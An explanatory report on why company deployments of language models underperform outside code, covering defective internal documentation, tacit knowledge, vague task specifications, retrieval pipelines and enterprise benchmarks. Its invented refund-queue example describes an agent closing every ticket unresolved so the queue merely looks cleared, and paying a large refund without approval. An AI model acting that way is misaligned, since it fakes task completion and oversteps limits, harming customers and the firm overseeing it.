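# Why company deployments of language models struggle with uneven documentation and vague task specifications

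## What a language model needs from a company to do its work

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and companies use the same models to answer staff questions about internal rules, draft reports, handle customer requests and write software. A *deployment* is a company's regular use of a model in its work, as opposed to a *pilot*, which is a limited trial. The purpose is usually an *automation gain*, which is the time or money the company saves by giving work to a model, minus what it spends on set-up, checking and correction.

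Language models often seem to help less in other kinds of work than they do in software development. One explanation is a difference in what companies supply to the model. The model comes with the general ability a deployment needs, meaning skill at reading, writing, reasoning and calculating. The company has to provide information about the firm and a *task specification*, a statement of what someone wants done.

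### What training leaves out

A model gets its general ability from training. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes how a model learns to predict the next word in unfinished sentences such as "Instead of turning left, she turned ...". Its predictions are largely random at first. They improve over millions of sentences as training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers it uses to make predictions. According to OpenAI, the weights hold patterns rather than copies of the texts. A model learns grammar, arithmetic, the usual layout of an invoice and the general idea of a refund because they recur across many texts.

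A language model's training data mostly excludes a firm's internal documents. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists public web pages, data from partner organisations, text generated by other models and, subject to privacy settings, individual users' conversations. The text alone exceeds 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). But OpenAI did not design its web crawler to get past paywalls or passwords, and passwords normally protect a firm's wiki, tickets and mail. Under OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company also does not train by default on what customers enter into its business products. The training data may well include a firm's public pages, but only as they were when the crawler last visited. The crawling ended around May 2026, so the data from it cannot include a returns policy that a shop rewrote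 in June.

A model can rarely work out a company's private rules, such as a shop's policy on returns. They are what *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) calls "arbitrary facts", which follow no pattern, like people's birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in the training data, but they are much more likely to get a birthday wrong if it appears only once, in an obituary. The paper derives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts from the share of questions that occur exactly once in training, excluding "I don't know" answers. The idea goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If 200 sentences in a sample of 1,000 each concern a person whom no other sentence mentions, there is about a 20% chance that the next sentence concerns somebody entirely new, about whom the model has learned nothing. It has also learned nothing about a shop's private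 returns policy.

A language model can answer questions much better when it is given the right document. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, first with no document and then with the right one. They used five question sets, on material including fictional patient records, corporate earnings reports and IBM support notes. The average score rose from 24.9 to 73.6 out of 100. The 24.9 partly reflects guessing, because two of the sets are multiple choice. On the earnings reports, where the answer is a calculated figure, the score rose from 2.9 to 66.8.

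The gap was smaller at a real company, a district heating firm in Beijing. *Wnuan* (Shi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 707 questions based on the firm's documents. A mid-sized model without access to the documents gave acceptable answers to 52.8% of them, and adding passages found by search raised this to 73.0%. Partly correct answers counted as acceptable, and 160 of the questions tested general knowledge, so some of the unaided score probably reflects what anyone in the trade would know. Automatic judges also found unsupported facts in 65.9% of the unaided answers. A model can evidently answer some questions about a firm from general knowledge, but it may fill the gaps with made-up facts.

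A company can instead train a model further on its own documents. Shi and colleagues reached 91.5% acceptable answers that way, but the model's average on three general tests fell from 88.6 to 83.4. Rakotonirina and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Supplying the document scored 73.6, while the best method that changed the model's weights or added trained parts scored 64.5. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Rakotonirina and colleagues gave the model the right document, whereas the search at the heating firm found nothing from the relevant business area for 274 of the 707 questions. The Beijing training also took more than 220,000 question-and-answer examples, and a firm that trains its policies into a model must retrain it when they change.

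### Context, retrieval, agents and harnesses

A company can avoid that retraining by giving the model information when it works on a task. Information supplied this way is called *context*, as distinct from what the model learned in training. Context is a limited resource. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns that models recall details less accurately as the context grows longer.

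A company could not paste all of its internal documentation into a prompt anyway. *Internal documentation* here means everything a company has written down about its own work, including policies, procedures, wikis, tickets, messages, records and database descriptions. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) imitates one technology company's documentation with roughly 500,000 generated documents. About 275,000 come from internal chat and 120,000 from email, while wikis and other structured documentation make up 5,000.

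The usual way to choose from so many documents is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The company puts its documents into a searchable index, often cut into short passages. For each question, the software searches the index and places the best matches in the context, and the model uses them to write its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which contrasts the knowledge in a model's weights with an outside memory that people can inspect and replace. Replaceable memory appeals to companies because they can change the answers by editing a page, without retraining the model.

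The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes RAG as the default for enterprise deployments that use documents the vendor did not train on. The survey adds that reliability depends on the search, since a model that receives the wrong passage will quote it accurately. One measure of the search is *recall*, the share of the documents needed for an answer that the search finds. High recall does not guarantee that the documents are correct. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* presents a commercial product of this type, which searches the company chat, files, email and tickets that each employee is allowed to see. OpenAI notes that the most accurate answer is often scattered across several of these tools.

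Many deployments go beyond answering questions. An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools such as search, files and company applications. Anthropic's short definition is "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) adds that an agent decides as it works whether to continue, ask for information, check its progress or stop. A *clarification* is a question the agent asks a person about the task.

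The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its context and runs its tools. de Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, compares the model to a draught horse and the harness to the tack that connects the horse to the cart. By this definition, a harness has to keep the loop going, connect the model to tools, manage what enters and leaves the context, and impose some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says a harness should aim to provide "everything useful and nothing irrelevant or misleading" at every step. This is hard to do in a company. A harness can find two pages about refunds, but unless somebody has marked one as out of date, it has little beyond dates and file locations to indicate which one is misleading.

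### What a task specification contains

Besides information about the company, a model needs to be told what to do with it. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a full specification into the goal, the context (here, the task's inputs, sources and working environment) and the constraints, such as which actions need approval. *Underspecification* occurs when any of these has several reasonable readings or when a requirement is missing.

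Two test tasks show how instructions can become less specific. One task specifies a precise count of the lines in a file. Its ambiguous version calls for a suitable summary, and its incomplete version identifies the file but names no deliverable. The other task, a sales report, first points to the authoritative source, then refers loosely to available sources, then gives no guidance on sources. The intended result is the same in every version, so an agent given vague instructions can do sensible work and still fail.

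*Specifications* (2024) distinguishes a statement of what a task should accomplish from a way to verify that a solution accomplishes it. A software team may write a requirements document for the first and automated tests for the second. Such a test is a *verifier*, a check that can determine with little effort whether an output is right. Programmers also have many *training-style examples*, which are recorded pairs of a task and a good result. Applications such as customer support often depend on people to judge the output because the task specification lacks essential background.

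Colleagues can work from vague requests because they share background knowledge. People often write instructions for a model as if it had the same knowledge, a mistake Anthropic describes as guidance that "falsely assumes shared context".

### An invented example: the refund queue

In this invented example, an online shop sets up an assistant to handle refund requests. The assistant is an agent that reads each request, searches the shop's internal documentation, and can pay a refund, refuse one or close the ticket. The current policy page allows refunds within 30 days of purchase, but an old wiki page still gives the limit as 14 days. Only the support manager knows the exceptions, such as counting the days from delivery when a parcel arrives late. This is *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their work but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The manager tells the assistant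 to "clear the refund queue".

| What the assistant does | Where the failure comes from | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a request made on day 20, after the search returns only the wiki page | Documents: a stale page contradicts the current one | Someone deletes or marks the old page |
| Refuses a request made on day 35 for a parcel that took two weeks to arrive | Documents: nobody wrote the exception down | The manager records the exception |
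| Closes every ticket without deciding the claims, so that the queue is empty | Instruction: "clear" has several readings | The manager asks for a decision on each claim |
| Pays a very large refund without approval | Instruction: it contains no limit on payments | The manager states the sum above which to ask |
| Miscounts the days between two dates | General ability | The shop uses a better model or a date calculator |

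The documents and the instruction cause separate failures, so fixing one would not fix the other. Even if the documents were flawless, an instruction to "clear" the requests could still mean paying them, deciding them or just closing them. Explaining "clear" would remove that ambiguity, but the assistant would still turn away the customer on day 20 because it would be working from the same documents.

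Documentation and instructions overlap somewhat. An instruction that named the policy page as the only authority would get the day-20 customer the right answer without anyone editing the wiki, and the shop could put the payment limit in a policy document. The assistant needs the information from one source or the other. It could also ask, but only if something prompts it to. An assistant that finds both pages can raise the conflict with the manager, but one that finds only the wiki page sees a clear rule and a late request, and has no obvious reason to ask.

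Researchers have built similar test environments. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer must write the operating policy for an online retailer's support agent from old case transcripts, email archives and other records. The simulated client, the retailer's head of support operations, knows a few rules that were never written down, and knows which version is current where the records disagree. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) gives customer-service agents a bank's knowledge base of 698 documents, including step-by-step protocols that branch according to the customer's situation. These constructed settings suggest that the refund case is a realistic kind of task, but they don't show how often real companies are in the shop's position.

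### The explanation in six premises

Set out in full, the explanation runs as follows:

1. The work that companies want to hand over needs firm-specific information.
2. That information is often missing, stale or contradictory.
3. Models make errors when it is.
4. People state tasks vaguely, and models guess at what they meant.
5. Source code suffers less from both defects.
6. Therefore automation gains are smaller outside code.

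The experiments with and without documents support premise 1, although the heating company's questions show that the need is a matter of degree. Premise 2 concerns the actual state of companies' files, which an artificial collection cannot establish. Sun and colleagues, for instance, deliberately put misfiled, near-duplicate and conflicting documents into theirs to imitate what they take real companies to be like. Premises 3 and 4 can be tested in the laboratory, where a researcher can damage a document or make an instruction vague, hold everything else fixed and count the errors. Testing premise 5 requires comparing different kinds of work.

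Premise 6 does not follow from the other five alone, because they concern errors and it concerns time and money. If the refund manager can quickly spot a wrong refusal, the shop may keep most of its gain despite the outdated wiki page. Gains could also be small for reasons largely unrelated to documents or instructions, such as weaknesses in the models, company software that an agent cannot operate, legal caution, or staff who keep working as before. Premise 6 therefore needs measured results from real company deployments and a comparison with these other causes. Smaller gains outside code would fit several of the causes equally well. Stronger evidence would come from a company that repaired its documents or instructions, kept the same model and staff, and saw its gains rise.

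## How internal documentation falls short, and why

The refund assistant's wrong refusals on day 20 and day 35 came from two different defects in the shop's documents, an outdated page and an unwritten exception. Company documentation can fall short in at least seven ways, each with its own remedy.

### Seven defects

| Defect | What it means | Example from the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written | No document answers the question | No page covers refunds to a different bank card | Someone writes the rule |
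| Not findable | A document answers it, but the reader's search or access rights do not reach it | The answer is under "goodwill credit" and staff search for "refund" | Someone adds links or search terms, or grants access |
| Outdated | The text was true until the firm changed | A page names a courier that the shop dropped last year | Someone updates or retires the page |
| Duplicated with different facts | Copies of one text have drifted apart | The original lists a return fee of $7, a copy $5 | Someone removes the copy |
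| Contradictory across departments | Two departments each stand by their own rule | Sales promises free returns and finance charges for them | Someone with authority over both decides |
| Dependent on unstated terms or exceptions | The text is correct for insiders, who know what it leaves out | "30 days from purchase", although staff count from delivery when a parcel is late | Someone adds the term or exception |
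| Wrong or blank fields | The record of a particular case is false or empty | An order has no delivery date | Someone corrects the record, or the form that produces it |

A missing exception is harder for a reader to notice than a missing rule. A careful reader who finds no rule about refunds to another card knows to ask, but one who finds a refund rule without its exception for late parcels sees a clear answer that is wrong for the case. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, call this kind of omission the "boundary gap". Their example is an instruction to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution, which makes no exception for the customer who wanted to know the refund amount and became angrier with each expression of sympathy. The paper's argument is conceptual, but it draws on field research such as Julian Orr's study of copier technicians, who diagnosed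 faults partly by swapping "war stories" about cases that the official documentation did not cover.

A reader cannot always identify the defect from the documents alone. Suppose the shop's consumer policy allows returns for 30 days and its trade terms allow 14. The pages cause no trouble until a plumber with a trade account buys a lamp for home on the ordinary website. If all the staff know that the account type determines the return period, both pages are correct and only need a sentence saying so. If sales grants such returns and finance reverses them, the departments disagree, and somebody must choose a rule before the pages can be fixed. The wording of the two pages could be identical in both situations.

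Age is also a poor guide to whether a page is outdated. A page from 2015 is current if the rule has not changed, while a page edited last week may contain an old rule in a new layout. The shop's 14-day wiki page is outdated because the shop changed its limit. If a clerk had mistyped the number while copying the policy, the same two pages would be duplicates with different facts, and checking the original would show which number was right.

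Whether a document is findable depends on who is looking. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) reviews research on knowledge sharing and proposes software to improve it. Some of that research found that separate units of a company develop different names for the same things, so a query can fail even though the answer exists. Access rights can have the same effect, for example when the assistant has no permission to open a finance page.

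Blank fields are ambiguous in another way. An empty delivery date may mean that the parcel is still on its way, that the courier's system failed to report its arrival, or that the customer bought a download. The blank is a defect if the reader needs to know which and cannot tell. But better records would not supply all missing information. Li and Zhao describe decisions in which staff know exactly what they need to find out, such as whether a customer wants sympathy or a remedy, but can learn it only from the live conversation.

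### Unwritten and unwritable knowledge

Some knowledge is missing from documents because the people who have it cannot state it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." People who can ride a bicycle coordinate many small muscular movements without being able to describe them, and may even be wrong about how they keep their balance. Polanyi argued that they rely on these movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and that they would lose the ability to ride if they switched their full attention to the movements.

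Similarly, most people can recognise a friend at a glance, but any description they give would fit many strangers. Polanyi mentions that the British police helped witnesses assemble a suspect's face from a file of 550 features, and that the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks but cannot use them until they have practised with patients. An experienced claims handler who senses that a refund request is dishonest probably has this kind of knowledge.

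This does not explain every gap in a company's files. Polanyi accepted that observers can sometimes state part of what a skilled person cannot. Motion studies, which break a skill down into its movements, can identify some of what a cyclist does. Polanyi thought such accounts are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised every movement still has to discover how to combine them. Learners also have to use their own intelligence to get from the words of any instruction to the act.

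Asking someone about a specific case can help separate knowledge that is merely unwritten from knowledge that is unwritable. The support manager can state the exception for a late parcel in a sentence when asked, so it is merely unwritten. When asked how to spot a dishonest claim, the manager may list a few signs and then flag a claim that shows none of them, which suggests that some of this knowledge is unwritable. The manager remembers other exceptions only when somebody describes the right case. These fall between the two kinds, which fits the view in *Tacit Knowledge and Knowledge Conversion* that tacit and explicit knowledge lie along a continuum.

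The exceptions in the shop and in Li and Zhao's customer-service example are easy to state once somebody asks. This suggests that offices could write down much of what their documents lack, but both examples were chosen to make a point, so they cannot show exactly how much.

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka studied how companies turn tacit knowledge into text. Nonaka (1994), in *A Dynamic Theory of Organizational Knowledge Creation*, describes four ways in which knowledge changes hands or form:

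- *Socialisation* passes tacit knowledge between people through shared experience, as when an apprentice watches and imitates a master.
- *Externalisation* puts tacit knowledge into words.
- *Combination* produces new written knowledge by sorting and merging what people have already put into words.
- *Internalisation* turns written knowledge into skill through practice.

Externalisation takes repeated conversation. In Nonaka's account, team members use metaphors for what they cannot yet describe, use analogies to work out where the comparison holds, and arrive at a model, such as a product prototype, whose specification other people can read. Retrieval-augmented generation mostly performs combination. It can merge ten pages about refunds into one answer, but it cannot add the manager's exception if no page contains it. A firm can also rely on socialisation, training competent staff for years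 by seating them next to experienced colleagues, without producing any documents.

Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge is captured when people try to make it explicit. One case is a bread machine by the Japanese manufacturer Matsushita, whose design drew on the way a baker twisted dough. In *The Human-Machine Knowledge Spiral*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2026) acknowledge a published critique of the claim that the machine contains the baker's tacit knowledge. They rely on the weaker claim that developing a product can put some useful knowledge into a lasting form. A company's documents may only need to meet that weaker standard. For example, a sentence about late parcels can get a customer the right refund even if it captures very little of a manager's judgement.

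### Whether models can learn what nobody has written

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain which kinds of work computers took over. He points out that a conventional programmer has to understand every step of a task before a computer can carry it out. Computers therefore replaced people in tasks with explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and clerical work. They made less progress with tasks that people perform without knowing the rules, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl or writing a persuasive paragraph. Autor calls this limit "Polanyi's paradox".

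According to Autor, engineers have two ways around this limit. One is to change the surroundings so that the machine needs less judgement. In some warehouses, Kiva Systems robots carried whole shelves to workers, who did the harder job of picking out the goods. A shop could similarly simplify its policies by counting every refund deadline from delivery, so that it no longer needs an exception for late parcels.

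The other way is machine learning, in which a computer infers how to do a task from examples. This is a serious objection to blaming poor documentation. If models can pick up tacit patterns from examples, a company may not have to state its rules at all. Language models have already proved the objection partly right, since they write persuasive paragraphs without anyone having programmed the rules. Chatterji and colleagues call what such systems acquire "tacit machine knowledge". It is as hard to put into words as the human kind, but a company can copy it cheaply as software. (Aaron Chatterji is OpenAI's chief economist, although OpenAI did not support the paper.)

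The paper's main example is NotCo, which makes plant-based food with the help of an AI system named Giuseppe. In an early attempt at plant-based milk, Giuseppe proposed a recipe containing dill, and the milk came out green. NotCo's chefs and food scientists made and tasted the system's recipes, recorded their judgements and fed them back to Giuseppe. By 2021, more than twenty of them were testing over a hundred recipes a month. The paper concludes that a machine may learn everything an organisation has written down and still miss what its members take for granted.

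NotCo's chefs passed on some of their judgement without writing rules for it, which supports the objection. But the company also had to produce a steady supply of tested examples. Public text contains very few of a particular shop's refund decisions, though it contains a vast number of persuasive paragraphs.

The shop's old tickets may provide examples, but they can have the same defects as the written policy. If the shop has decided 10,000 refund requests, a model could learn from them that late parcels get extra time, provided that the tickets include delivery dates. If those dates are missing and the manager approved the exceptions by phone, the tickets show only that some requests on day 35 succeeded and others failed.

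In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) note that systems trained on past data can fail in situations with few precedents, though they expect this weakness to shrink as models learn to generalise from fewer examples. One sentence from the manager about an exception that has come up twice in ten years would probably be more useful than the whole archive.

### Why firms write down less than they know

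A well-run firm has good reasons to leave a lot undocumented. One is that knowledge needn't be written down if the person who has it makes the decisions that depend on it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, Hayek (1945) held that a planner could never gather all the knowledge that good decisions require. Much of it concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorries are travelling half empty this week or where there is spare stock. Hayek concluded that the people who have such knowledge should make the decisions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig apply the argument inside firms, for example to a café manager who knows the neighbourhood's tastes. If that manager also sets the menu, nobody needs to write those tastes down.

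Firms can also direct questions to the people who know the answers. In the economist Luis Garicano's 2000 work on knowledge hierarchies, frontline staff solve common problems and pass the hard ones to experts, so staff who know whom to ask don't have to learn the rare answers themselves. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes these hierarchies as the result of firms trying to use tacit knowledge effectively.

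Asking a colleague how to handle an exception can take less time than documenting it. Suppose, for illustration, that an exception comes up ten times a year, and each time a clerk and the manager spend ten minutes of combined time discussing it. Writing and approving a page would take three hours, and checking it would take another hour each year. Over two years, the discussions take 200 minutes and the page would take 300, so the firm is right not to write it. But an assistant that applies the general rule without asking will get every case wrong. If each mistake takes 30 minutes to correct, the firm will spend 600 minutes on corrections over the same period. A firm may therefore have enough documentation for its staff but too little for a model.

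A page that would benefit the firm may not benefit the person who has to write it. The manager spends three hours writing it, while the benefits go to clerks, other departments and people who have not joined yet. Sundaresan's review reports that employees are often too busy to set out what they know, do not know who could use it, and have no prompt to share it. These findings explain why gaps arise, but the review gives no figures for how many company pages are stale or duplicated.

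Documents also go out of date unless somebody maintains them. Sundaresan describes this happening to company directories that list what each employee knows. As workloads rise, people stop updating their entries, and eventually everyone abandons the directory. Policy pages can go out of date in a similar way. A manager who changes the refund limit and tells the team has solved the immediate problem, but may not know that another department copied the old limit into its own wiki.

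A firm could pay people to write and maintain documents, but it would have trouble judging their quality. It can check that a manager delivered a page about refunds, but it cannot easily tell whether the page leaves out an exception that only the manager knows. Ide similarly argues that experts and the beginners they train cannot write a complete contract for passing on tacit knowledge, because that knowledge is part of a person's experience and outsiders cannot verify it.

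Knowledge also gives its holder bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a headquarters and local managers who divide their earnings according to the *Shapley value*, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In a simplified example with invented numbers, headquarters owns a branch that earns 100, and only its one manager knows how to run it. Neither can earn anything without the other, so each receives 50. If the manager writes everything down and headquarters could use the document to earn 80 alone, the manager adds nothing when joining first and 20 when joining second, for an average of 10. Headquarters receives the other 90. The branch still earns 100, but the manager has lost 40 by documenting the job.

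In the 1980s, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system that told each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields explained that the shop manager's job was to execute the plan, not to make it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to make more local knowledge transferable in this way, which could weaken workers' bargaining power and their incentive to develop expertise.

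However, deliberate withholding is probably not the main reason knowledge goes unshared. Sundaresan cites research that found such withholding to be widespread, but attributes most unshared knowledge to lack of time, opportunity and awareness.

Fear of blame may matter more for exceptions, because people often discover them when something goes wrong. Li and Zhao warn that employees may keep quiet about failures if the company permanently records those failures under their names. Research on monitoring suggests that the company's purpose matters. In one study that Sundaresan reviews, close supervision of military officers reduced knowledge sharing by damaging their relationship with their superiors. In another, employees shared more when the monitoring was meant to help them develop, while monitoring meant to deter misconduct had no significant effect.

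## How gaps and contradictions in documents become wrong answers

A defect in a firm's files causes an error only when a person or program relies on it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a document goes through six steps before it affects an answer, and different defects affect the process at different steps.

Suppose the support manager in the refund example has now written down the exception for late parcels in the last paragraph of the policy page, but the old wiki page with its 14-day limit is still online. A customer whose lamp took two weeks to arrive asks on day 35, "Can I still send this back?" The right answer is yes, because only 21 days have passed since delivery.

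### One question in six steps

1. *Splitting.* The software cuts each document into passages, often a few hundred words long. The 30-day rule and its exception can end up in different passages, and the second may begin "In such cases" without any sign of which cases it means.
2. *Indexing.* The software stores each passage in a form that it can search. If it stores the text without the date, author or folder, no later step can use them to tell the current page from the old one.
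3. *Searching.* The software compares the question with the stored passages and picks out candidates. The customer wrote "send this back" and the policy page uses the word "refund", so the search may miss it. It will also miss any page that the assistant has no permission to open.
4. *Ranking.* The software puts the candidates in order and keeps the best few. If three departments have copied the old wiki page, the copies can take three of ten places and push out the exception.
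5. *Reading.* The model receives the question and the remaining passages. If they include both the 14-day and the 30-day limit, it has to choose one or report the conflict.
6. *Answering.* The model writes a reply. If it has the rule without the exception, it will probably refuse the refund.

Wrong or blank fields can also cause wrong answers. If the order record has the wrong delivery date, the assistant can find every rule and still miscount the days.

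In simple systems, the language model is used only in the last two steps. A better model may reason better about the passages it receives, but it cannot use a passage that the search missed. Search failures matter more when an answer needs several documents. Suppose a search has an 80% chance of finding each necessary document, independently of the others. It will find all the necessary documents for 80% of questions that need one, but for only 33% of questions that need five.

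### Three ways to search

Keyword search looks for the words in the question. A standard formula, BM25, scores a document higher the more often those words appear in it, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for document length. Keyword search works well for a project codename or an order number, but badly when the customer and the policy page use different words.

Vector search is designed to match text by meaning. An embedding model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages with the closest lists, so a question containing "send this back" can find a passage containing "refund".

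However, two texts can be close in meaning and still contradict each other. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 facts and generated a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. A small embedding model put all three kinds of sentence in one overlapping cluster, and a larger one only began to separate them. A simple extra calculation trained for the purpose did separate them, so the embeddings contain some of the information needed to tell them apart, but ordinary vector search does not use it. Pages with refund limits of 14 and 30 days cover the same subject, so both will tend to rank highly in a search about refunds. Keyword search has the same weakness, because the pages may differ by only one number.

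An agent can explore the files instead. It lists folders, searches for exact words, opens documents and then decides what to try next. If a search for "send back" finds nothing, the agent can try "return" or "refund". This takes more time and computing.

### A test with half a million documents

Sun and colleagues compared the three methods in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, their 511,962-document imitation of a technology company's documentation. To make the collection untidy, they moved 5% of the documents to random places and another 3% to plausible but wrong places. They also generated near-duplicates with some facts changed, sometimes in another medium, such as a chat message that updates a customer record.

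OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 500 generated questions of ten types. Keyword and vector search each supplied ten documents per question. The agent, which also ran on GPT-5.4, chose how many to use and had up to ten minutes. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with recall in brackets where the question had a defined set of necessary documents.

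| Question type | Number | Keyword search | Vector search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, fairly similar wording | 175 | 79.4 (77.7) | 50.3 (48.6) | 65.7 (61.7) |
| One document, different wording | 125 | 44.8 (43.2) | 32.8 (24.8) | 42.4 (29.6) |
| Distant parts of one long document | 40 | 85.0 (90.0) | 57.5 (57.5) | 75.0 (75.0) |
| Several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0 (65.5) | 52.5 (49.2) | 37.5 (43.2) |
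| One document that meets several conditions | 30 | 76.7 (85.0) | 76.7 (83.3) | 76.7 (78.3) |
| Conflicting documents | 20 | 90.0 (82.5) | 60.0 (55.0) | 80.0 (72.5) |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 40.0 (46.5) | 40.0 (33.4) | 35.0 (59.0) |
| Informal or off-topic files | 20 | 85.0 (90.0) | 75.0 (75.0) | 90.0 (100.0) |
| Broad questions about the company | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Answer not in the documents | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
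| All questions | 500 | 68.8 (68.4) | 51.4 (46.0) | 60.6 (55.8) |

Keyword search performed best overall. It beat vector search on the differently worded questions, which the researchers had designed to favour vector search. They suggest that embedding models learn mainly from public text and have seen few internal codenames, support tickets or work chats. The agent gave fewer correct answers than keyword search, but its answers contained more of the necessary facts (61.1% against 56.0%). It also retrieved about two irrelevant documents per question, compared with nine for keyword search.

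Contradictory documents caused few of the errors. With keyword search, only 2 of the model's 156 wrong answers were to conflict questions. The researchers chose the mix of questions, so this count does not predict which errors would be most common at a real firm. But the success rates suggest that finding documents was often harder than reconciling them. The model correctly answered 18 of the 20 conflict questions, but only 56 of the 125 differently worded questions and 8 of the 20 that needed every relevant document. Even on the conflict questions, the method with the highest recall gave the most correct answers and the one with the lowest recall gave the fewest.

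Reconciling documents may also have been easier in this test than it is in a company. Each conflict question used a pair of documents in which one superseded the other, so it had a right answer, and its wording may have prompted the model to look for the discrepancy. The customer with the lamp doesn't know that the shop has published two limits, so their question won't hint at a conflict. If sales and finance disagree about who pays for returns, there may be no newer document to settle it.

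Twenty questions is also a small sample. With a standard 95% margin of error, the success rate is between about 70% and 97% on conflict questions and between about 36% and 54% on differently worded questions. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The documents are synthetic, and the chat threads stay on topic more than real ones do. But the collection resembles real company files in how similar each document is to its ten nearest neighbours, which indicates how many similar but wrong documents a search has to reject. This similarity averaged 0.83 both in the test collection and in files from the researchers' own company, compared with 0.69 in a collection of web pages.

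That company, Onyx, develops enterprise search software, so it has a commercial interest in a test that makes search look difficult. But the three methods in the table are generic baselines, and anyone can download the documents and questions to check the results.

When the researchers increased the collection from 5,000 documents to the full set, recall fell for both keyword and vector search. A pilot that searches one team's folder may therefore do better than a deployment that searches the whole company's documents.

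### Finding the evidence and reading it

An earlier test, *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025), separates the difficulty of finding evidence from the difficulty of using it. It simulates a software company with 530 employees and 30 products, and its 39,190 items include chat messages, meeting transcripts, documents and records of code changes. One question is which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a product. To answer it, a system has to collect bug reports from chats and meetings, match them to customers, and exclude bugs that a code change has already fixed.

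The best agent, running on GPT-4o, scored 33 out of 100. More revealing are the scores of a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the researchers made its search easier:

| What Gemini 2.5 Flash had to work with | Average score |
|---|---|
| An agent's search of the whole company | 25.4 |
| An agent's search of the relevant product's data | 41.9 |
| All of that product's data, without a search | 76.6 |
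| Only the evidence needed for the answer | 85.8 |

Giving the model all of the product's data instead of making it search raised the score by about 35 points, and removing the irrelevant material added only nine more. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores are out of date, but the pattern matches what Sun and colleagues found. The agents also searched poorly. In 50 runs that Choubey and colleagues examined by hand, the GPT-4o agent tended to accept the first result instead of searching further.

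Giving the model all of a product's data, with no search, is not a general solution. One product's data made up about 3% of the simulated company's total, and a real firm would first have to know which 3% to supply. Llama 3.1 405B, a weaker model, also did worse with all of the product's data (18.2) than with an agent's search of it (35.3).

Gemini lost the last 14 points to failures of reading and reasoning. In one common mistake, models assumed that employees who discussed documents from an earlier release had also worked on that release. Current models still have trouble applying long documents to a task. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* lists results for HANDBOOK.md, a test of agents modelled on how professionals follow corporate policy. The best model listed, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 52.3%.

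### What decides whether a model notices a conflict

A model can notice a conflict between two documents only if both reach its context, and even then it may not point it out. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, gave 13 models 309 cases in which the supplied passages contradicted each other. The share of contradictions the models recognised ranged from 18.5% (GPT-4.1) to 44.3% (DeepSeek-R1).

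These rates can't be compared directly with the 90% that GPT-5.4 achieved with keyword search, because the two tests measure different things. Sun and colleagues checked whether the answer was right, while Miao and colleagues checked whether the model detected the conflict. A model can give the right figure without mentioning the wrong one. Miao and colleagues also used older models, and their questions came from real queries in company systems instead of being written around a discrepancy.

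A model can answer correctly without mentioning that its source documents conflict. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, ran 25 general-knowledge questions against four document collections. In one collection, they paired each clean document with a copy containing false facts, such as a speed of light of 250,000 km/s. Passages retrieved from this collection were, on average, the most similar to the questions, but the answers scored lowest on average for agreement with the passages. In four cases, the model gave the right answer even though a retrieved passage contradicted it, so someone checking only those answers would not have found the false documents.

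The audit is small, with one run per question and one human evaluator, and its authors work for the company whose platform they used. Its questions also gave the model an advantage that it would lack in a company. The correct speed of light probably appears many times in a model's training data, which can help the model choose between two passages, but for a shop's refund limit it has only the documents. *ConflictRAG* (2026) makes a related distinction between conflicts among documents and conflicts between a document and what the model learned in training.

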